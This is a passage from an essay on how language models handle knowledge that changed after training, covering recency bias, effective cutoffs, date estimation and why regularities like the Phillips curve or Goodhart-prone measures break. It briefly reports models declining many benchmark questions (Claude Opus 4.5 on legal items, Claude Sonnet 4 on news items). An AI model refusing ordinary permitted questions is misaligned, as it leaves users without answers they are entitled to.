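Refusals again lower some of the figures for models working alone. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 single-provision questions and got 45% of the others right. But all three models had trouble with dates, applying the right version without error in only 12–35% of answers to the single-provision questions.

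The date filter worked better than search for every model, partly because every question stated the date of the events, which people often leave out. Some amendments apply to past events or exempt cases already under way, and the filter would get those wrong because it looks only at the date of the events.

Not all of these failures are evidence of recency bias, because a model can also miss the old rule by not knowing it. To test for the bias more directly, the researchers split the questions by event date, at October 30, 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the later events than on the earlier ones. In the other settings the difference was about 0.05 and could have been due to chance. The researchers think search tools favor recent pages and so return the current law, but the web search result could also arise because old versions of a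 statute are harder to find online. They describe their overall evidence for recency bias as mixed, which seems fair.

The evidence for the bias is stronger in how models rank documents. According to *Asking For An Old Friend*, Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages, and language models ranked the passages with later dates higher. The paper also mentions that Zhu and colleagues found that language models show both "nostalgia bias", or doing better on older material, and "neophilia bias", or favoring recent information too much. A single model can show both biases on different subjects.

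Guan and colleagues ran a similar test in medicine, changing only the year in their questions so that the outdated recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its earlier level, depending on the model. GPT-5 gave the older recommendation 38% of the time when it was correct for the year in the question, compared with 15% when the current one was correct. The year therefore had some influence, but usually didn't change the answer.

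This result is evidence against the explanation based on the amount of text. If older guidance dominates the training data, models should recall it better than its replacement, but they recall it much worse. Guan and colleagues suggest that training may cause models to forget older material. The test may also be partly responsible, because in both of the sample questions they print, the option matching the current guideline is the longest of the four substantive answers. If that is common, a model could score well by choosing the most thorough-looking option, regardless of the year in the question. This would also help explain why some very small models did better on current guidelines than much larger ones.

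In another experiment, the models judged an old and a new recommendation separately for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time for 4% of the pairs. For 13% it endorsed the new recommendation for every year, including those before it existed, and for 78% its answers followed no consistent pattern. The scoring was strict, because one stray answer among 54 could make a pair count as a failure. GPT-5 also had to endorse the old recommendation as far back as 2000, even if the organization had not yet issued its first guideline. The 4% is therefore probably too low, but the irregular answers still suggest that GPT-5 had no firm sense of when the advice changed.

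Search tools helped only somewhat. With a collection of biomedical tools called ToolUniverse, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% on current guidelines and from 38% to 52% on older ones. With another system, Biomni, its accuracy on current guidelines fell by three points. In one case the model retrieved the correct guideline along with several other documents, and then answered wrongly. In the legal study, accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed only the date filter from the retrieval system. Retrieval often brings in text from several periods, so the model still has to work out which period each text belongs to.

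### Attitudes in different years

The share of a population that holds some view is a base rate, and it can change a lot within a generation. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' predictions reflect such changes. It draws 10,360 pairs from 72 countries, using two international survey programs that repeat the same questions over the years. Each pair is one question asked in one country in an earlier and a later year, for example France in 2010 and 2020. The models had to predict what percentage of people chose each answer.

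To compare two sets of percentages, Saha and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's answers moved along the scale. Surveys asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule was a good way to govern the country:

| | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% |

For evenly spaced answers, the distance is the average gap between the two years' running totals. In 1996 the totals after the first three answers were 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9 percent, and in 2018 they were 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2 percent. The gaps are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, which average about 25 points, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that recorded only the most common answer would have shown no change.

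Saha and colleagues call a distance of 0.03 or less stable, up to 0.10 moderate, up to 0.20 strong, and anything larger very strong. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B. For each model, they dropped the quarter of question-and-country combinations where its knowledge seemed weakest, so a complete lack of knowledge about a country should not explain the results.

When attitudes had shifted at least moderately between two years, a model's predictions for both years were usually closer to the real answers from the same one of those years. This happened in 80–87% of the pairs, depending on the model. Each prediction was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9–15% of the pairs.

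The two predictions matched the later year slightly more often than the earlier one, so this result does not show a preference for old attitudes. The high percentages come partly from pairs whose real answers were close together. In a moderate pair, the two years differ by less than 0.10, and Llama-3.3-70B's predictions for such pairs missed the real answers by more than 0.05 over three quarters of the time. With errors that large, both predictions can easily be closer to the same year's answer. When the shift was very strong, both predictions still matched the same year in 67–79% of pairs, which is better evidence that the models treat attitudes as fixed.

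The models predicted the direction of large changes much better than their size:

| Range across the six models | Moderate | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for both years | 16–56% | 12–46% | 10–33% |
| Predicted change divided by real change (median) | 0.60–0.95 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Agreement in direction (median; 1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.21–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.84–0.92 |

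The last two rows leave out pairs for which the model predicted no change. In the remaining pairs, when attitudes had shifted very strongly, the models typically got the direction right but predicted only about a third of the shift. When attitudes had been stable, the models predicted a noticeable change in 30–36% of pairs.

A sensible forecaster who knew that attitudes often change, but not which ones had, would make some of the same errors. They would predict a modest change nearly everywhere, which would be too small for the largest shifts and too large where nothing happened. The results therefore suggest that the models have little information about when particular attitudes changed, but not necessarily that they treat attitudes as fixed. The models also had to return the percentages immediately, without explanation, which may have made their answers worse.

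Good accuracy on a country's stable attitudes can mask poor accuracy on those that have changed. On questions about democracy and political engagement from one of the surveys, the models predicted both years accurately in 71% of stable pairs but only 17% of pairs with strong or very strong shifts. Accuracy on stable pairs was about the same for Western countries as for the Middle East and North Africa, but on large shifts it was 35% for Western countries and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa.

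Saha and colleagues compared each model's predictions with and without the year in the question. Naming the year helped about as often as it hurt, and it changed the average distance from the real answers by less than 0.01. The exception was very strong shifts, where naming the earlier year brought predictions for that year closer by 0.03 to 0.05, a small gain compared with the real change of at least 0.20.

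All of these surveys took place by 2022, before the models' training cutoffs. The results are therefore about how models date what they know, not how they handle attitudes that changed after training.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, reached similar conclusions with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They combined ten survey indicators to place 40 countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured between 45% and 68% of the movement. Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt hardly changed where the models placed a country, but this was a weak test because a question with no year also suggests the present.

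When not given a year, the models gave answers about a country that most resembled a survey averaging 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one. These figures probably exaggerate the delay. A model's answers can resemble an earlier survey but not one that hasn't happened yet, so random error makes the model look out of date. For a country with three surveys, picking one at random would give an average lag of one survey. The models' lags were between 0.67 and 0.97 surveys.

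In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three rounds of the World Values Survey. Averaged over countries, both models' answers fit the latest round best. They suggest this is because the people whose feedback shapes a model during training hold present-day views, and because recent opinions are easier to find online. But they compared rounds only for countries that the models already matched well, and they chose those countries using the latest round, which probably tilted the comparison toward it.

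Daryani and colleagues also tested four models on six countries whose values had moved one way and then turned back, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe. The models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 combinations of model and country, where a reversal counted only if it had a sharp turn and at least half of the real movement. Most countries in the sample had become more secular and more concerned with self-expression, so a model can get the direction right for most of them by assuming that every society moves that way. That assumption is itself a learned regularity, and it fails for the countries that turned back.

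## Does a model know how much time has passed since its training?

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) describe asking Meta's Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter need medical attention. The model answered from older US thresholds, which are higher and so less protective. It expressed no doubt and didn't mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. Meta gives the model's training cutoff as December 2023.

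Such a question contains no sign that the rules have changed. A model could still infer that they might have changed by comparing its knowledge cutoff with today's date, for example if its knowledge ended in 2023 and the question came a year or two later. But models often have neither date.

### Where the model's knowledge ends

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured models' perplexity on each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best.

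Three models trained on the Pile best fit Wikipedia versions from March 2020. This was correct, because the Pile includes three copies of Wikipedia from that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best fit versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of it had arrived through Common Crawl, since even a new crawl picks up many old copies of pages. The developers' filters for removing duplicates missed copies that differed in small details such as citation numbers. Falcon's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data, but a model trained only on that data still best fit versions from about January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

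An effective cutoff of 2019 means that the 2019 wording outweighs other versions, though RedPajama may still have learned from later ones. The effective cutoff may be the more useful date for rules and recommendations, since older versions of these can also outweigh newer ones.

Pęzik and colleagues instead looked for the point where a model's knowledge of the news runs out. Their benchmark has 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm finds the dates at which the average score suddenly drops. Each question concerns a single fact, so the benchmark can date a model's knowledge but can't test the regularities the model has learned.

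| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

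Grok 4 gave a training cutoff about a year too early, although it answered questions about most of that missing year very well. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was two years too early. A model has little evidence about its own cutoff, because most of its training text predates it and describes older models. OpenAI gave the same September 2021 date for the original GPT-4, so GPT-OSS-120B may have repeated a date that was common on the web. This is a guess, but it would explain the large error.

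Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 on questions from February 2023 onward, and to 0.05 on questions from December 2024 onward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop marks the end of an early stage of training. However, more than a third of the 35 models they tested show the same drop, and these models come from nine companies, so a shared cause seems more likely. Perhaps the questions get harder from that month on, or the public text that all the companies use changed. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer nearly half the questions from the period between its two drops, so part of the lower score may reflect caution rather than ignorance.

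Newer models show similar discrepancies. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, gave models a multiple-choice quiz about events on particular days. GPT-5.4's results agreed with OpenAI's published cutoff. Anthropic's published cutoff for Claude Opus 5 is May 2026, but its knowledge seemed to go no further than that of models with a January 2026 cutoff. A quiz on software package versions gave the same result. These were informal tests by one person, and Shankar calls all the dates estimates.

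### Why the last months are thin

People keep writing about a month for years after it ends, just as they had written more about older Cochrane reviews than about newer ones. Suppose they write 100 pages about a typical month within three months of its end, and 400 pages within three years. A model with a June 2026 cutoff will have trained on roughly 400 pages about a month in the spring of 2023, 100 about March 2026 and fewer still about May 2026. A new model in 2029 could train on 400 pages about March 2026.

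A model's training data can mention older years more often than recent ones. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in text used to train OLMo2, an open model with a December 2023 cutoff. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. They also tested two sizes of OLMo2 that hadn't yet gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to answer questions and follow instructions. Asked to complete sentences such as "The host city of the most recent Summer Olympics was", the models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff 4% of the time and a real but older one 81% of the time.

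Changes in regularities probably take longer to appear in training data than news events do. A resignation gets most of its coverage within days, but a weakening link between income and loan default appears in print only after someone has studied it. A model's effective cutoff for such relationships may therefore be much earlier than a news quiz would suggest.

Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic puts the end of the training data at July 2025, while its *Claude Fable 5.1* page puts the reliable cutoff five months earlier, at February 2025. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. Unless Anthropic deliberately added a lot of recent text, the model's knowledge of the last few months before that date is probably less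 extensive than the label implies.

Thin coverage also means that a model will date its cutoff too early if it places it where its knowledge becomes sparse. In the data from Pęzik and colleagues, 20 of the 34 models with a measurable cutoff gave a date earlier than their last measured drop, and about nine gave a later one. Some of the models that gave later dates, such as the Llama models, gave exactly the date their developer had published, so they had probably learned it in post-training. A model that hasn't been taught its cutoff should guess a later date than its memory suggests.

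### What year the model takes it to be

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested models' sense of the current year in two ways. In the verb-tense test, a model continues a phrase such as "In 1960 there". If it gives more probability to "was" and "were" than to "is", "are" and "will", it treats 1960 as past. The first year for which the past-tense verbs are less probable is the year the model implicitly takes as the present. In the direct test, the researchers asked for the current year in ten wordings.

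In the verb-tense test, the year implied by thirteen models without post-training was off from their training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. For the same models, the lowest-perplexity month from the Wikipedia method was off by 2.71 years, though that method was meant to find the dominant version of a source, not the end of the data. The verb-tense result also held with other phrases, including ones where the verb comes before the year. But tense followed the date only when the phrase contained a year. OLMo2 still favored the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", even though those Games were more than two years after its cutoff.

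Asking the model directly for the year worked badly before post-training. The smaller version of OLMo2 gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. After post-training it answered 2023 every time. To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated its post-training with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model settled on 2021. When they added 200 to all the years, it answered 2223. The stated year therefore comes largely from the post-training examples, while the year implied by verb tense comes from the general text the model was trained on earlier.

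The two also seem to work differently inside the model. In a larger OLMo2, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity that represents whether a year counts as past. Copying its value from a prompt with another year changed the verb to match. They found no consistent counterpart for the stated year.

They then tried to move both years at once. The simplest method was a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before the conversation, which read "The current year is" followed by a target year. They tried all 351 targets from 1900 to 2250 on a version of OLMo2 whose post-training had included such prompts. The stated year matched the target 94.6% of the time and the year implied by verb tense matched 1.7% of the time. Without the special training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. They also tried post-training on shifted years, and edits to a small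 part of the weights. Here are the results for two of the targets:

| Method | Target 1988: stated | Target 1988: implied by tense | Target 2029: stated | Target 2029: implied by tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Post-training on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2030 | 2029 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2029 | 2022 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2029 |

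Each weight edit moved the year it was aimed at and left the other close to where it had been.

The 1.7% figure makes prompting look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Only six of 351 target years matched, but most of the targets were decades or centuries away from the training data. The year implied by tense was always between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must be among those twelve years. The implied year therefore matched the prompted one about half the time in the range that matters to someone using a model a few years after its cutoff. Some matches may be luck, since the implied year usually stayed in the early 2020s whatever the prompt.

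Results for other models vary a lot. With a date in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B gave the right year every time and used the matching verb tense for 53.3% of the targets. Qwen3.5-9B also gave the right year every time but used the matching tense for only 1.1%. Gemma3-4B used the matching tense more often (39.9%) than it gave the right year (23.1%). Size doesn't explain the pattern, and all of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

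### What verb tense can tell us about reasoning

A model chooses between "was" and "is" in one prediction, but judging whether a lending rule still holds takes several steps. The model has to subtract its training cutoff from today's date, consider how often such rules change, and adjust its answer. If it can state the year, it can do the subtraction in writing, regardless of which verb it would have chosen. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test any task like this, so their results don't show that a model given the date will reason badly about change.

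They are more worrying for premises that a model never writes down. When a chatbot tells a mortgage applicant "You should have no trouble", it may not have worked out how much time has passed since its training. Its assumption about lending, like its choice of verb, comes from patterns in a large body of older text, and a date in the prompt might leave that assumption largely unchanged. The survey and guideline studies in the previous section support this by analogy, since naming a year in the question often changed the answers very little. But those studies asked about particular years instead of telling the model today's date, and none of them compared a model's verb tenses with its assumptions.

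If the analogy holds, a model must be given the date and should also be made to use it, for instance by working out how much time has passed since its training before it answers. The same mismatch between a stated and an implied year may partly explain why some models treat recent news as false. It is also a reason to distrust forecasting experiments that put a false date in the prompt.

### Estimating the date when nobody gives it

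Many products give the model the current date. Shankar found that OpenAI inserts it into all requests to its recent models, even requests from other companies' software. Without it, models tend to answer as if no time had passed since training. When Shankar asked models for today's date, their answers roughly tracked the end of their factual knowledge. OLMo2 answered 2023, which is clearly wrong because its training data ran to December 2023 and nobody could have used the finished model that year.

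A better estimate adds three things:

today's date = training cutoff + lag from cutoff to release + time since release

Developers' pages give recent lags. The cutoffs below for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The other cutoffs and most of the release dates come from Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?*, a table that links each model to its developer's documents. Where a developer gives only the month of a cutoff, the lag runs from the end of that month.

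| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | February 1, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 13 |

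Jozefiak lists 20 models, of which ten have a published cutoff. The median lag for those ten is about five months.

Time in service is harder to estimate, because the newest models haven't retired yet. Anthropic promises at least a year for Fable 5.1. Going by the dates in the models' names and Anthropic's retirement dates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lasted about 12 months, Claude 3.5 Haiku about 16 and Claude 3 Haiku about 25. Claude 3 Opus reached its retirement date after 22 months. Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 13 months, from May 2025 until the shutdown announced in Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice to users of its automation software.

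The five models were in service for a combined 88 months. Each ran for at least 12 months, so their first years account for 60 of the 88, and only one model lasted beyond its 22nd month. If every model received the same number of requests in each month of service, half of all requests would arrive within about nine months of a model's release.

Combining this spread with the ten lags, and treating the two as independent, gives a median of about 14 months between cutoff and request. In 80% of cases the gap lies between 6 and 25 months. For a model whose training data ended in June 2026, the probabilities are:

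| Current year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% |
| 2027 | 60% |
| 2028 | 28% |
| 2029 | 2% |

If such a model has to name a single date, it should name one around the end of August 2027. If it names its cutoff year, 2026, it will be right about one time in ten.

The assumption of steady use probably makes the estimate somewhat too late, because many users move to a new model as soon as one appears. Shorter service would also make the estimate earlier. If every model were retired after 12 months, the median gap would be 11 months instead of 14, though the best guess would still fall in 2027. Long-lived models such as GPT-4o, which has more than three years between its cutoff and its planned shutdown, make the estimate later.

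If a model estimates the date by adding a fixed interval to its training cutoff, any error in the cutoff produces an equal error in the estimate. Grok 4 reported a cutoff of late 2023. Adding 14 months to that would give a date around the start of 2025, months before xAI released the model. Adding 14 months to the correct cutoff, November 2024, would give January 2026.

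## Which regularities are most likely to have broken?

A model may conclude that about fourteen months have probably passed since its cutoff, but it still has to decide what to doubt. Most of what it learned will still hold, so doubting all of it equally would damage good answers along with bad ones. A pattern's long record is weaker evidence that it still holds than it looks.

### Why a long record is not enough

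Flames have always come with heat, so people expect heat from the next flame. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked what justifies this expectation. The expectation depends on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson sets out Hume's argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning can't prove the principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, because any argument from past experience to new cases already relies on it. Hume concluded that people make the inference out of habit.

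The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before some future time T, or blue and not examined before T. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about emeralds first examined after T. Goodman (1984) held that a valid induction needs the right categories as well as the right form. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) describes Goodman's own solution as relying on entrenchment, roughly the idea that people should prefer terms like "green" that they have often used in predictions.

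Laws often change on a set date, so a property like grue, which is strange for an emerald, is ordinary for a law. For example, "a tenant's objection needs a handwritten signature" and "a tenant's objection needs a handwritten signature until the end of 2024" agree about every German tenancy before 2025. The second was correct, but choosing the more entrenched rule would have meant choosing the first.

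*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) argues that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones, and that each induction depends on some fact about its subject matter that justifies it. Norton compares two inferences of the same form: "Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do" and "Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do." Chemists trust the first after a few measurements, but the second is weak, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures.

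Norton's examples concern samples, but the idea extends to dates. The licensing fact has to hold both when somebody wrote the training text and when a user asks the question. The melting point of bismuth depends on its atomic structure, which doesn't change, but the signature rule held only as long as a legislature left it in place.

The theory also makes the risk easier to manage, because we can investigate whether bismuth is an element even though nobody can say how reliable "some, therefore all" is in general. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to Norton, objects that the main disputes about induction are about standards and aims, which facts about the subject can't settle. For example, two lenders could agree on everything that affects default rates and still disagree about how much evidence they need before trusting an old figure. That is a fair objection to a complete theory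 of induction, but it is still useful to ask what keeps a regularity in place and whether that could have changed since the cutoff.

### Rules that change on a set date

A rule holds because some authority adopted it and still enforces it. The authority can replace it, and the new rule then takes full effect on a single day. Tax thresholds, treatment guidelines and bank policies can all change this way.

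Some rules are due to change on dates known in advance. A temporary measure has an expiry date, and many thresholds rise every year. A legislature may also pass an amendment months before it takes effect, so the training text may describe the new rule as still to come. The model then has to notice that the date has passed, and the results on verb tense give some reason to doubt that it will do so unprompted.

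When a rule changes, the regularities that depend on it change too. The base rate "landlords usually defeat objections sent by email" lost its support when the signature requirement ended. A regularity can also break when officials stop enforcing a rule that stays on the books, and a search for the rule's current text won't reveal that change.

### When people adapt to a policy

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. This relationship, the Phillips curve, suggested that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the trade-off would disappear when a government tried to exploit it.

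Lucas imagined sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of their own product but not the general price level. When that price rises unexpectedly, the seller can't tell whether demand for the product has grown or all prices have gone up. Only the first is a reason to produce more, so the seller attributes part of the rise to each cause. Averaged over all markets, and measured in percent, this gives

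output above normal = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here β is how strongly sellers respond to a real rise in their own relative price, and θ is the share of an unexpected rise that they attribute to their own market:

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

The variance τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level, and σ² measures how much the general level tends to differ from what people expected.

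Suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so θ is 0.5. People expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and in a year with none it is 1% below. An economist who plots these years will find a steady line, with output half a percent higher for each extra point of inflation. The line implies that permanent inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. A policy of 6% inflation does this at first, but once sellers expect 6%, inflation no longer exceeds what they expect and output returns to normal. If the policy also makes inflation so erratic that σ² triples, θ falls to 0.25, and even unexpected inflation has half its former effect on output.

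The economist's data were accurate, but the line depended on people expecting about 2% inflation, and the policy changed what they expected. Lucas wrote that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his time, but not the later shift in the curve.

Lucas found a similar problem with tax credits for new equipment. A firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. Using plausible interest and depreciation rates, he calculated that a credit that was typically off for five years and then on for one would raise the amount of equipment firms want about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. The ratio would probably be smaller if firms needed more than a year to adjust. A model that learned the effect of tax credits from a period when firms expected them to last could still badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

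Forecasters in Lucas's day coped with such changes by refitting their equations and shifting them to offset recent errors. A language model can't refit itself this way, so it should be especially careful with regularities that depend on people's expectations when a government or central bank may have changed policy. Lucas thought people would usually adapt slowly, but that some policies, such as an openly temporary income tax surcharge, would immediately change the share of their income that people spend.

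### Measures that become targets

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser to the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a call center handles 1,000 calls a day. 400 of them last under five minutes, and 320 of these short calls (80%) solve the customer's problem, because easy problems are quick to solve. Only half of the longer calls succeed. The company then starts paying a bonus for short calls, and staff begin to cut off 400 difficult calls a day before the five-minute mark. Now only 320 of 800 short calls succeed. That is 40%, below the old rate for longer calls, so a short call now suggests that the problem was not solved.

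A model can check for this kind of fragility by asking whether anyone has recently attached money, rank or admission to a measure. Benchmark scores are a clear example, since developers who compete on a benchmark have a reason to train for it. But some measures stay informative after they become targets. Race times do when there's a prize for the fastest runner, because the main way to get a better time is to run faster. The call center's measure failed because staff had an easier way to improve their results.

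### Signals that become cheap to fake

A signal can also lose its value because a new technology makes it easier to produce, even if the rewards stay the same. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that employers can learn something from a signal that is useless in itself, if good workers find it easier to produce than bad workers do. A carefully tailored job application used to work this way.

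*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured what happened to such applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers send a bid and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, and the platform added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

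A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. The five criteria about tailoring, such as whether the worker had understood the task, counted double, and near-copies of a worker's other proposals scored zero on those five. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. Galdin and Silbert also measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged about a minute and a half.

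| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in a worker's bid with the same effect on hiring as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of score | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in that chance when effort doubles | +3.5 points | +3.2 points |

The last row holds score, bid, reputation and several other things constant. The five-star results cover only hired workers, and the later period has just 1,659 of them. But the later estimate of zero has a margin of error of about half a point either way, which rules out the old figure of 1.7.

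The timing suggests that language models were the main cause. Before ChatGPT, a three-point rise in score went with a 30–40% higher chance of being hired. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its tool. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Other things also changed over the same period. For example, jobs received more than twice as many applications, which could have affected how employers read them.

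A model whose training text ended in 2021 would probably tell a freelancer that a tailored proposal greatly improves their chances, and tell an employer that such a proposal is a sign of a good worker. The first claim is now exaggerated and the second is no longer true. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before ChatGPT, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These are simulated results rather than observed changes in hiring.

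The value of a signal may also shift to whatever remains hard to fake. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not increase interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages that mattered less to recruiters. The paper also found that when recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

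### Why causes tend to outlast correlations

Two things can be correlated because one causes the other, because they share a cause, or because of how the cases were selected. A correlation may depend on several of these at once, and a change in any of them can break it, while a single causal mechanism depends on fewer things.

Suppose that in each of two years, 30% of borrowers who lose their jobs miss loan payments, compared with 2% of other borrowers. In the first year, the lender phones nearly everyone who misses a payment, so its call log identifies who missed one almost perfectly. In the second year, the lender sends app notifications instead, and the call log becomes almost useless. The log was a better predictor than job loss in the first year, but the calls were an effect of missed payments, and the lender could stop making them without changing why people miss payments.

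Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical method in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). It needs data from several environments, such as different years, countries or experimental conditions. For each set S of possible predictors, the method tests whether

P(y given the predictors in S)

is the same in every environment. It rejects the sets that fail and keeps only the predictors that appear in all the remaining sets. Under the method's assumptions, these are direct causes of the outcome, with a chance of error that the researcher chooses in advance. In the loan example, it would reject the call log. With enough data it would keep job loss, provided that the rate of job loss differed between the two years. If the environments are too similar, the method may not identify any causes.

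A language model can't run this test on its own weights, but it can apply the same idea informally, because its training text covers many countries and decades. A pattern that held through several recessions, changes of government and new technologies is more likely to still hold than one that lasted just as long under a single set of conditions.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim studied the related problem of when researchers can apply a causal result from one population to another, which they call transportability. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. They then use formal rules to determine which old results remain usable and what new data the researchers need.

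Suppose a job training program raises the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points for people under 40 and by 5 points for older people. In the original trial, half the participants were under 40, so the average effect was 12.5 points. Today only a fifth of applicants are under 40. If only the mix of ages has changed, the new average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. In general,

P\*(y given do(x)) = Σ P(y given do(x), z) × P\*(z)

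where the sum runs over all values of z, here the age groups. The asterisk marks the new population, and do(x) means that somebody sets x deliberately instead of just observing it. The correction in the medical example, which replaced only the prevalence, used similar reasoning. If the program's effect within each age group may also have changed, the old trial can't supply the answer.

For the mortgage applicant who asked a chatbot about their chances, the practical question has different answers for different premises. The figures are invented, and the premises are ordered roughly from most to least durable.

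| Regularity | What keeps it in place | What could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| At the same interest rate, a longer loan costs more in total | Arithmetic | Nothing |
| People who lose their jobs miss more payments | Most people repay out of wages | Insurance or benefits that cover repayments |
| About 2% of borrowers default | Employment, interest rates, house prices | A recession |
| A payslip is good evidence of income | Convincing forgeries take skill | Software that makes them easily |
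| The bank lends up to 4.5 times salary | A decision by the bank or its regulator | A new decision, on any day |

### Mechanisms that change and correlations that last

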